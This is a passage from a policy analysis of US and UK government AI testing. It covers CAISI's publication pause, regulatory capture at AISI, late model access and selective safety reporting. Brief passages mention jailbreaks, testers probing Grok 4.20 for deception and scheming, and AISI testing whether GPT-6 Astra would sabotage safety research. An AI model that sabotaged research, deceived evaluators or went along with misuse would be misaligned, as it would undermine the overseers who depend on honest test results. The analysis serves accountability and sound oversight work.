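- the joint test of o1;
- a trial run on Meta's Llama 3.1 with Britain and Singapore in late 2024;
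- a study of security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The true number is probably somewhat higher, but even ten reports would be less than a quarter of the total. The Llama exercise is also a doubtful entry, because it used three public benchmarks, at least two of which the participants thought were probably too easy to distinguish good models from better ones, and NIST described its purpose as learning how to run joint tests. Llama and the DeepSeek models are open-weight, so of these four reports, only the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 depended on a company's permission.

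CAISI stopped publishing reports in June 2026. Administration officials told it to pause them while the government put the new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources.

A second reason for secrecy is in the order itself, which requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at cyberattacks. Those three agencies also decide how capable a model must be to come under the process. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, describes these provisions in a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research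 on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

There are good arguments for keeping some details of this testing secret. Criminals can use a report that ranks models by hacking ability to choose a model, and publishing a test based on intelligence about a real adversary can reveal that intelligence. Reports on unreleased models would also reveal companies' plans to competitors.

All of these arguments are compatible with publishing some findings. In 2024 AISI held back its biology findings and published the rest, and the US institute published scores on publicly available hacking challenges. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help outside researchers and the companies that build tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

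The first reason has also become less convincing. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026, which should have completed much of the work the pause was meant to allow. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November 8. Congress had begun asking in August why CAISI was not publishing, and the White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about the office.

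The White House's testing framework is also secret, although it is voluntary and deals with commercial products, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check which models companies are supposed to submit, or whether they have submitted them.

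### Fixing flaws in private

Unpublished findings can still make models safer. A developer that learns of a weakness before release can repair it while few people know about it, and a public report at that stage would mainly help attackers. OpenAI's repairs after the British tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, for example, did not depend on a public report. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of its agreements.

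It is harder to know how often companies act on testers' findings. Outsiders know about OpenAI's repairs because someone described them afterwards, and both companies and testers have more reason to describe a repair than an ignored warning. The Sonnet test is less reassuring. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before release, presumably including how easily jailbreaks had worked, but NIST does not mention any resulting change in its account of the test. Anthropic may have made one, or it may have judged that its other protections were enough.

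Developers can fix flaws privately only if the testers share their findings. Under the 2024 memoranda, the institute planned to give the companies feedback. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director can decide that sharing a classified assessment is inappropriate. The NSA both protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it could have reasons to keep a newly discovered technique to itself. There is no public evidence that it has done so with a finding about an AI model.

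And private repair does not help customers who are choosing a model, or legislators who are deciding whether voluntary testing is enough.

### Dependence on the White House

The administration paused publication, and no developer had to object for that to happen. CAISI's research therefore depends on the political leadership that directs it as well as on the companies that supply the models.

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director after four days. Transformer reported that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The Associated Press described it as a firing, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave CAISI, so Burns may have lost only the top job.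 The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also run CAISI temporarily. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

Burns's removal matters for the tests because Anthropic is one of the companies whose models CAISI examines. If someone can lose the directorship over a connection with Anthropic, staff have a reason to avoid looking friendly to the company, whatever the tests show. Political pressure can therefore make testers too harsh or too lenient, depending on the developer.

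Control also moved towards the White House. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd addressed his June letter about publication to them, which suggests he already thought they were the ones to ask. By October the administration had renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

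A White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. That reasoning has some merit, because a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it. Some people outside the administration also thought the move could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

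Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. They did not cite a case of this, but outsiders would have no way of noticing one without published reports. The administration also has a political interest in good results because it chose in September to rely on a voluntary accord with the companies.

CAISI's small budget makes it harder to resist pressure from either side. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and the Associated Press called it "tiny" and reported that it had lost staff. It therefore has to choose which models to examine closely, and it relies more on the expertise of the companies and of other agencies. In the o1 test, for example, specialists from the NSA and three other government bodies helped the US institute with hacking and biology. An office this small could not afford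 that expertise itself, so it depends on outside specialists for some of its work.

On June 25, 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not by itself stop a president from choosing the director or holding back a report. Congress would also have to vote separately to provide the money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. More funding would make CAISI less dependent on the companies' help, but part of that funding would result from lobbying by a company whose models it tests.

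## Britain's partnerships with the companies it tests

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also promotes AI in public services and tries to attract technology investment to Britain. In 2025 the department signed memoranda of understanding with three of the developers whose models AISI tests: Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December.

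| Company | Public services | Other aims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI tools to help people find government information and services | Scientific research, secure supply chains, support for start-ups, and data on how people use AI |
| OpenAI | AI across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | Possible investment in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has chosen for data centres |
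| Google DeepMind | A "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of Gemini based on England's school curriculum | Automated laboratories, and priority for British scientists in using the company's research tools |

Only one of the three memoranda promises AISI access to any models. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The agreement runs for 36 months. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree only to continue Anthropic's existing research with AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer still. It lists things the partnership "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information.

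"Priority technical access" is close to the "early or priority access" that Sunak announced in 2023. Like that announcement, the text doesn't specify how many days AISI would have, which model versions it would get or whether it would get them before release. All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding.

None of the partnerships commits either side to a payment, but the government uses the companies' products. Jackson (2025) reported in *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US and China* that "Humphrey", a set of AI tools the government launched in January 2025, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for jobseekers. Anthropic says the project builds on its memorandum with the government.

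The department also wants investment. When it announced the Google DeepMind agreement, DSIT (2025) said a technology pact with the United States had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone. That total is for British technology as a whole, so it doesn't measure what the three developers promised, but it gives an idea of how much the government thinks it could gain from good relations with American technology companies.

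The same department therefore tests the models, uses them and courts the companies that make them. The conflict-of-interest clause in the Google DeepMind memorandum covers only future procurement, where a partner might gain an unfair advantage over rival bidders. It does not address the conflict between testing a company's product and wanting the company's help.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory of regulatory capture is about companies that use regulation to keep out competitors. Later researchers widened it to include companies that get regulation weakened. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, it is not capture if a company persuades officials to do something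 sensible, or if officials make a bad decision without industry influence.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broader definition of capture as any process through which special interests affect state intervention. This definition is too broad to be much use here, since every company that negotiates the terms of a test affects what AISI does. Neither definition requires anyone to take a bribe, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise says the process "need not be a corrupt one".

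Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, mostly in the United States, and asked how companies influence policy. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10 and the control of information in 9. Most did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had. The counts reflect what experts considered important, which may differ from what happens most often. The interviewer showed them a list of possible mechanisms, which probably affected their answers.

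The theory of regulatory capture needs some adapting for AISI, which issues no licences or fines and has no power to stop a dangerous product. But ministers and MPs rely on its findings when they decide whether to legislate, so a captured AISI that tested too leniently could weaken the case for a law without anyone lobbying against it.

### Material interest

Companies can influence officials by changing what those officials, or their employers, stand to gain. Wei and colleagues give donations, gifts and the prospect of a job as examples, and mention a variant in which a company invests in a legislator's district. The interviewees did not discuss that variant, but it is the closest to Britain's situation. A department that hopes a company will build data centres could lose that investment if its own institute embarrasses the company.

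Google DeepMind also has a separate research agreement with AISI. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the company's account of that agreement, calls it an important part of the company's broader collaboration with the government, and AISI describes it in much the same way. If relations over testing went badly, officials might therefore worry about the school and laboratory projects too.

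The government has also given AISI a part in promoting AI. When it renamed the institute in February 2025, it said a "revitalised" AISI would boost public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake", according to a copy of the announcement in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* for the technology pact, the two governments plan to promote AI exports and to bring AISI and CAISI together in a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". As ministers argue, honest testing can build confidence, but an alarming result can destroy it, so an institute that both tests AI and promotes it has to decide how prominently to announce such a result.

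These partnerships are documented, but any effect on test results is inferred, and no public evidence shows that DSIT asked AISI to soften a finding. Being a customer might even help the testing, because a department that runs a public service on a model has its own reasons to learn the model's faults, and its custom gives it some leverage to ask for access. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raised the possibility that regulators who depend on OpenAI's tools will favour the company, but noted that the memorandum left Britain free to take a rival's offer. With three competing partners, the government is less dependent on any one of them.

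AISI is publicly funded, which removes the most obvious material interest. At least some of its computing is public too. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) pointed to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for British AI research that the government had announced that September. But tests of a closed model whose weights stay with the company have to run on the company's machines, and the memoranda do not settle who pays for that computing.

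The rules on personal finances are fairly strict. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023 and stayed as chair when it became AISI. He held stakes in four companies directly within its scope. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to gain nothing personally from his stake in Stability AI. He sold the three stakes at their June 2023 value, so he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment.

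Hogarth also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and to keep what he learned at AISI from his outside businesses. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but withdrew from its decisions about companies directly within AISI's scope. The agreement made an exception for passive minority stakes held through collective funds. Even so, it deals with conflicts of interest better than most. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found many examples elsewhere of officials who owned shares in companies they regulated, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

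### Staff who move between companies and government

Researchers call the movement of staff between an industry and its regulators the "revolving door". It can lead to regulatory capture because an official who hopes for a job at a company may treat it leniently, and one who came from a company may bring its assumptions with them.

AISI's technical leaders came largely from the companies it tests. Markson reports in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that Jade Leung was governance lead at OpenAI before she became AISI's chief technology officer in 2023. Geoffrey Irving, later AISI's chief scientist, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. One AISI job advert presents colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind as an attraction of the post.

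Neither Leung nor Irving went back to a developer. In September 2026 Leung gave up her full-time jobs for personal reasons, became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving, who still advises AISI, left to start a nonprofit that will study alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

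Until that September, Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones. OpenAI's memorandum describes a possible role for the company in those zones. It is hard to keep testing separate from investment policy when one person works on both, though nothing public suggests that Leung let one job influence the other.

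In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that when he left DeepMind he thought most of the safety research he cared about was better done inside a developer, where researchers have fuller access to the best models. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames it, "uncharitably", on his "AI lab blinders". He argues that company safety teams choose from a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

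That is evidence for what Wei and colleagues call cultural capture, in which officials share an industry's assumptions without being pressed to. But Irving changed his mind while working at AISI, which suggests that officials can also abandon those assumptions. None of the experts in the interview study suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry, which is what some researchers think financial regulators did with banks.

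More of the staff moving to companies have come from the government around AISI. DSIT publishes the conditions it sets for officials who leave for outside jobs, and its 2025 list includes two who joined Anthropic, neither of whom it listed as AISI staff. DSIT's head of AI engineering left on December 1 and started at Anthropic the next day. A deputy director for international AI policy left on February 28, 15 days after Anthropic signed its memorandum, and joined the company's external affairs team in March.

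DSIT barred the deputy director from contact with the British government for three months and from lobbying it specifically for Anthropic's benefit for a year. She also had to leave ongoing policy discussions immediately and could not use privileged information. But the department expressly allowed her to work on "all aspects" of the new memorandum. The conflict of interest would be much more serious if she had helped negotiate it, but the published conditions don't show whether she did.

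Two people with political roles in AISI's creation also took jobs at Anthropic. One was Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the institute and who became a senior adviser to the company. AISI grew out of a meeting he held in Downing Street in 2023 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* describes his dealings with Anthropic while in office as limited and finds no suggestion that he made any decision in expectation of the role.

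Matt Clifford, who had told MPs in 2023 that the companies had agreed to pre-release testing, took a job at Anthropic dealing with governments. He planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. The House of Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest". He then resigned from ARIA but agreed to stay until November 6, 2026, while ministers looked for a successor, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

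The early US institute had a similar case. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached the 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025), and later joined Anthropic. Federal law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, and bars former officials from representing a company to the government over agreements they handled personally. It does not bar them from working for that company. Nothing public indicates that Kelly was considering a job at Anthropic when she dealt with the company.

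By 2026 Washington had taken the opposite approach. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relayed a Washington Post story that Collin Burns lost the CAISI directorship because he had worked at Anthropic. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, Mitchell reported. Fall, his successor, came from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, and Raman, the acting director after Fall, was a former university dean. Choosing leaders from outside the industry reduces one risk of capture, but CAISI lost someone who had seen from the inside how two of the main companies it tests build their models.

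### Reliance on the companies' information

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that capture is more likely in industries where change is fast, companies know much more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few companies. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance look for experts, and the best-informed experts often work for the companies. Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought AI companies used their greater knowledge mainly by withholding facts, for example about training data, and by publicising flattering examples.

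The memoranda give AISI more information but also make it more reliant on the companies that provide it. Google DeepMind is to share indicators of AI progress and of AI's economic effects. The Anthropic memorandum proposes that the government use the company's Economic Index, a set of data about how people use its models, to understand AI's place in the economy. Few outsiders could collect such data. But when a company provides the figures on whether its product is replacing workers, it chooses what to count, and the government can't easily check the results.

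Companies also publish some of the details of AISI's work. When AISI described its collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, it referred readers to the companies' websites for details of how it had found and helped fix weaknesses in their safeguards.

Wei and colleagues treat agenda-setting as another form of influence through information, because companies can steer officials towards some problems and away from others. *Brainrot* (2026) objects that current priorities in AI safety follow company-led initiatives and technical research, and that policymakers overlook harms such as addiction and the loss of skills. According to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, AISI's agreement with the company begins with research on monitoring the reasoning that models write down and on AI's effects on economic activity. Both topics are worth studying,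 but Google has a large commercial interest in the findings on the second, and the agreement provides for joint publications.

The institute's focus changed most clearly in February 2025, when it was renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted a critic who was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute criticised the shift towards defence and national security. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported the change together with the memorandum Anthropic had signed the day before.

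The timing is poor evidence that Anthropic influenced the change, though it looks suggestive. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the technology secretary presented the new focus as part of the government's plans for national security and growth, which a government could have wanted without a company's prompting. The new focus also didn't protect developers from embarrassment, since security tests have produced some of AISI's least flattering results, including the broken safeguards and the simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra. But regardless of who had the idea, dropping bias removed a topic that affects many ordinary uses of AI.

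### The case for ordinary cooperation

AISI's defenders can argue that a competent testing body would be hard to staff without people from the industry. One interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study compared AI to the young nuclear energy industry of the 1950s and thought that few credible leaders on AI policy were unaffiliated with the AI industry. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government on lower salaries than companies pay. People who take a pay cut to test their former employer's products are not doing it for the money, although a later job could make up the difference.

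*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, attributes AISI's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and says the government should protect both. It adds that cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

The best evidence against capture is that AISI has published findings its partners would not have chosen to advertise. It published its account of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks 14 months after OpenAI signed its memorandum, and has also reported on an incident during its tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, though their source is DSIT's own annual report. These findings show that AISI does not suppress every awkward result, but it could still be publishing some and withholding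 others.

### How to tell the difference

Research on other public bodies suggests a way to test whether the prospect of future jobs influences officials. Wei and colleagues cite the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, who found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. This method works because examiners make thousands of similar decisions, so a pattern of leniency stands out.

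AISI has assessed too few models to show whether it criticises its partners less often than other companies. Suppose that half of the 30 models it assessed between 2023 and 2025 came from companies with memoranda, and that it published a serious criticism of about half of all the models. Even if it treated every company alike, the difference between the two groups' rates of criticism would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points. AISI would have to criticise its partners' models about 36 points less often than the others for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

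Outsiders would learn more from records of individual tests. AISI drafts much of each report before the model arrives, so anyone who could compare that draft with the published version would see which planned tests were missing. Outsiders would also learn from the comments a company made on a draft. Correcting a wrong number after a company complained would be ordinary cooperation, but softening a conclusion when the numbers hadn't changed would look much more like capture, unless AISI could give a technical reason.

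Dates would also help show whether AISI delays unfavourable findings. If it took much longer to publish them than favourable findings of similar complexity, it would need to explain why. The company might legitimately need time to fix a dangerous flaw, but the delay should then end soon after the repair.

A list of projects that AISI staff proposed and managers turned down, with reasons, would be useful evidence about how AISI chooses its topics. A second tester with equal access but no government partnership could check AISI's results. If that tester repeatedly found serious faults that AISI had looked for and missed, or had found and not reported, the memoranda would be harder to defend.

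## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the models testers see late or never

AISI can record individual tests only for models it receives. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, AISI did not yet have it. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had been the only leading developer reported to have given the institute a model before release.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | 0 | Google released the model as "experimental", with no safety report |
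| After March 25 | Not reported | Google gave AISI the model |
| April 16 | 22 | Google published a short model card (its name for a system card) for a "preview" version |
| April 28 | 34 | Google expanded the card to 17 pages, with results of tests for dangerous abilities |
| Late June | About 90 | Google published a longer technical report |

Most of these dates come from TIME, which reported in August that Google had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it. The date of the longer report comes from the Fortune article *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

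The April 28 update was the first to include substantial safety results, and by then the public had been using the model for more than a month. Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

According to the timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by the campaign group PauseAI, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions on April 9 about whether AISI had taken part in testing. Google said only that it had done its own testing before the release.

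### The parliamentarians' letter

On August 29, a group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The group included MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Their letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now has 63 signatories and concerns promises that Google and 15 other organisations made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

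The letter relies mainly on paragraph VIII of those promises. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" help to assess the risks of their models. A company could therefore keep this promise by announcing that no government had tested its model. Google, however, would not tell the public for five months whether any government had tested its model.

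Google could fairly reply that paragraph VIII sets no deadline and doesn't clearly require a separate explanation for each model. But on that reading, the promise would be almost useless to anyone deciding whether to trust a particular model.

The parliamentarians had a weaker case when they complained about testing before release. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deploying a model, but to consider evaluations by outsiders, such as independent testers and their "home government", only "as appropriate". It defines the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the signatory was Google, which has its headquarters in the United States. The text did not oblige Google to give AISI the model by any date. PauseAI partly recognises this difference in its briefing, which accuses Google of violating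 the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks but of explicitly violating paragraph VIII.

Google denied any breach. When critics first raised the matter in April, a spokesperson called the suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", Fortune reported. In August the company said that its models undergo rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told TIME that AISI had not tested the model before its public release, though a reader who saw only the August statement would probably conclude that it had. Google also gave TIME the names of three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

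The British government could find out from its own institute when it had received the model, but its public position was mild. In a written answer on July 7, the minister Feryal Clark said the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that AISI was in discussions with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

### When a model counts as deployed

The Seoul text does not define deployment, and Google and its critics used the word differently. On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the card was missing because the model was an "experimental" release. She said Google would release such a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, then publish a card at the production launch. Google likewise put off the full technical report until the 2.5 series became generally available, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro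 Preview Model Card* (2025).

Whether Google kept its word depends on what counts as deployment. If deployment means the production launch, Google published its first safety results early, and AISI may have received the model before deployment. The parliamentarians considered a model deployed once the public could use it. By that definition, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and was late with everything that followed.

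The parliamentarians' definition is better for deciding when safety testing should happen, because Google's release was hardly limited. Within days, Google had offered the experimental model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, and posted that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack could use it as easily as a finished model. Google's approach does have advantages, since developers discover faults in use that they would miss in a laboratory, and a company that keeps a model on its own servers can repair or withdraw it.

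They asked Google to adopt that definition, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers along with the exact dates of their work. Google's practice has since moved towards the first two requests. It launched Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, again "in preview", but this time it did not use the label as a reason to wait and published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) said the company had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI", but did not say how early.

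The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a survey of developers' practices by an American nonprofit, reports that one developer had at least nine outside testers, including AISI and CAISI. The longest continuous access any outside tester got before a release was between two and three weeks.

Google was even more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. It first released the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts and voluntarily gave the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The story does not mention AISI, but that does not show Google left it out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation. That is a large improvement on the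 unnamed "third-party external testers" of April 2025. This openness is still Google's choice, though, and a developer can also become less open, as Anthropic did when it launched Mythos 5.1 without prior testing by AISI.

### Launches without a safety report

Like Google, Elon Musk's company xAI released a model before reporting on it. xAI, which had also signed the Seoul commitments, unveiled Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). It published no system card at launch and still had not published one eight days later, when Nolan (2025) wrote *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

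xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date August 20, six weeks after the launch. TIME reported in its article on the parliamentarians' letter that xAI had yet to release any safety report. Either TIME missed the card or xAI published it later than the date suggests. PauseAI UK's director told the magazine that the group had chosen to focus on Google because DeepMind was nearby.

OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. OpenAI said it had done the testing before the launch. It declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

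OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 fits the Seoul text better than Google's argument about experimental releases. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But if a company decides for itself which of its models are at the frontier, it can also decide which ones need a report.

Without a report, outsiders can't tell whether a company tested thoroughly and was slow to write up the results, or did little or no testing.

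This gap has narrowed because xAI was publishing cards more regularly by 2026, though it is harder to check whether a card is good than whether it was published. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, has eight pages of results and references on misuse, deception and dangerous knowledge. Grok 4.20 was already on sale or free to use when xAI wrote the card. In the card for the later Grok 4.5, xAI wrote that the document's "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities.

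### Testing one version and releasing another

According to the Grok 4.20 card, outside testers received an "early snapshot" of the model. They tried to get past its refusals, focusing on catastrophic risks, and looked for deception and scheming. xAI did not name the testers, and the card does not include their findings. The published scores come from xAI's own tests, mostly of the final version. Readers can't use the outside tests to check those scores, because they have neither the testers' results nor any measure of how much the model changed between the snapshot and the final version.

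Changes late in training can make a model safer in one way and less safe in another. In an automated audit, xAI found that Grok 4.20 went along with misuse in ordinary chats 14% of the time, down from 33% for Grok 4.1. In agentic tasks where the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to the model) encouraged misuse, the rate rose from 20% to 32%. xAI attributed the increase to better instruction-following. Two snapshots of one model would usually differ less than these two releases, but a tester who saw only a snapshot from before such a change would miss the new weakness.

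Even a test of the right model can leave out a configuration that people use. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several agents working together, and xAI did most of its tests on the single agent. It published no multi-agent results on whether the model carries out malicious tasks or resists instructions hidden in a document.

When testing starts early, some difference between the tested and released versions is unavoidable. If a developer had to freeze a model for three weeks, it could not fix anything the testers found without making their results out of date. A sensible compromise is to test an early version at length and then repeat the most important tests on the final one. CAISI's agreements make this possible by allowing testing before and after release, and anyone can repeat some tests on a public model. As of December 2026, however, no general rule requires developers to tell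 readers how the tested and released versions differ. This gap in disclosure has narrowed less than the gap in safety reports.

### Picking the best of several results

A developer with several versions of a model can also choose a flattering result without falsifying anything. This problem differs from withholding flawed models because it arises even when all the versions are equally good.

Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model on 100 harmful requests each, and every version has a true compliance rate of 20%. Chance gives each result a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or four percentage points. If the company publishes only the lowest result, it will report a compliance rate of about 14% on average, although a new test of the same version would average 20%.

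The improvement comes from having ten chances to be lucky. If results follow a bell curve, each version has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations better than average. The chance that all ten fall short is 0.933¹⁰, or 50%, so half the time the best of the ten is more than 1.5 standard deviations better than average. On average, it is 1.54 standard deviations better. With only two versions the advantage would be 0.56, and with 27 it would be about 2.0.

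This calculation assumes that luck affects each result independently. If all ten versions face the same requests, an unusually easy set will improve all their scores, so the best one will stand out less. With a correlation of 0.5 between the results, its advantage falls from 1.54 standard deviations to about 1.09. If some versions really are safer, choosing the best one is good engineering, but its published score will still usually be too good because the company selected it partly for its luck.

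Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of selection in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the answer they prefer from two anonymous models. A few developers could test several versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers also entered identical copies of one model in the ranking, and the copies received different scores, so chance alone can separate entries.

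The 27 versions were probably not equally good, so we can't conclude that Meta gained two standard deviations by luck. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the study. A released model also keeps collecting votes, which gradually reduces the effect of a lucky start. Meta promoted an "experimental" Llama 4 model with a high Arena score but let people download a different version.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, and the study includes no evidence about versions developers gave to governments. The arithmetic applies most directly to safety scores companies publish about themselves. A government test can correct the bias. If a company picks a version because it did well on the company's own questions, and AISI then tests that version with unpublished questions, any luck in the first score will not carry over to the second. The correction fails if the company sees several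 of AISI's results and can choose which to disclose, or if it releases a different version from the one AISI tested.

A developer could largely remove the problem by stating how many versions it tested and retesting the chosen version with new questions, neither of which would reveal how it built the model.

### Models used only inside the company

Google and its critics argued about which kind of release should trigger testing, but some risks begin before any release. Thieves could steal a model's parameters, or an employee could misuse a version without the safeguards that customers get. A model that writes a company's code could also introduce flaws, including in the software used to train or monitor the next model. AISI examined a risk of this last kind when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra would sabotage safety research. That risk is greatest inside a company that does such research.

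A test just before launch comes late for these purposes. If staff use a model for 90 days before its release and outside testers get access for only the last 14, the testers start after 76 days of use. If the company never releases the model, no launch prompts a test.

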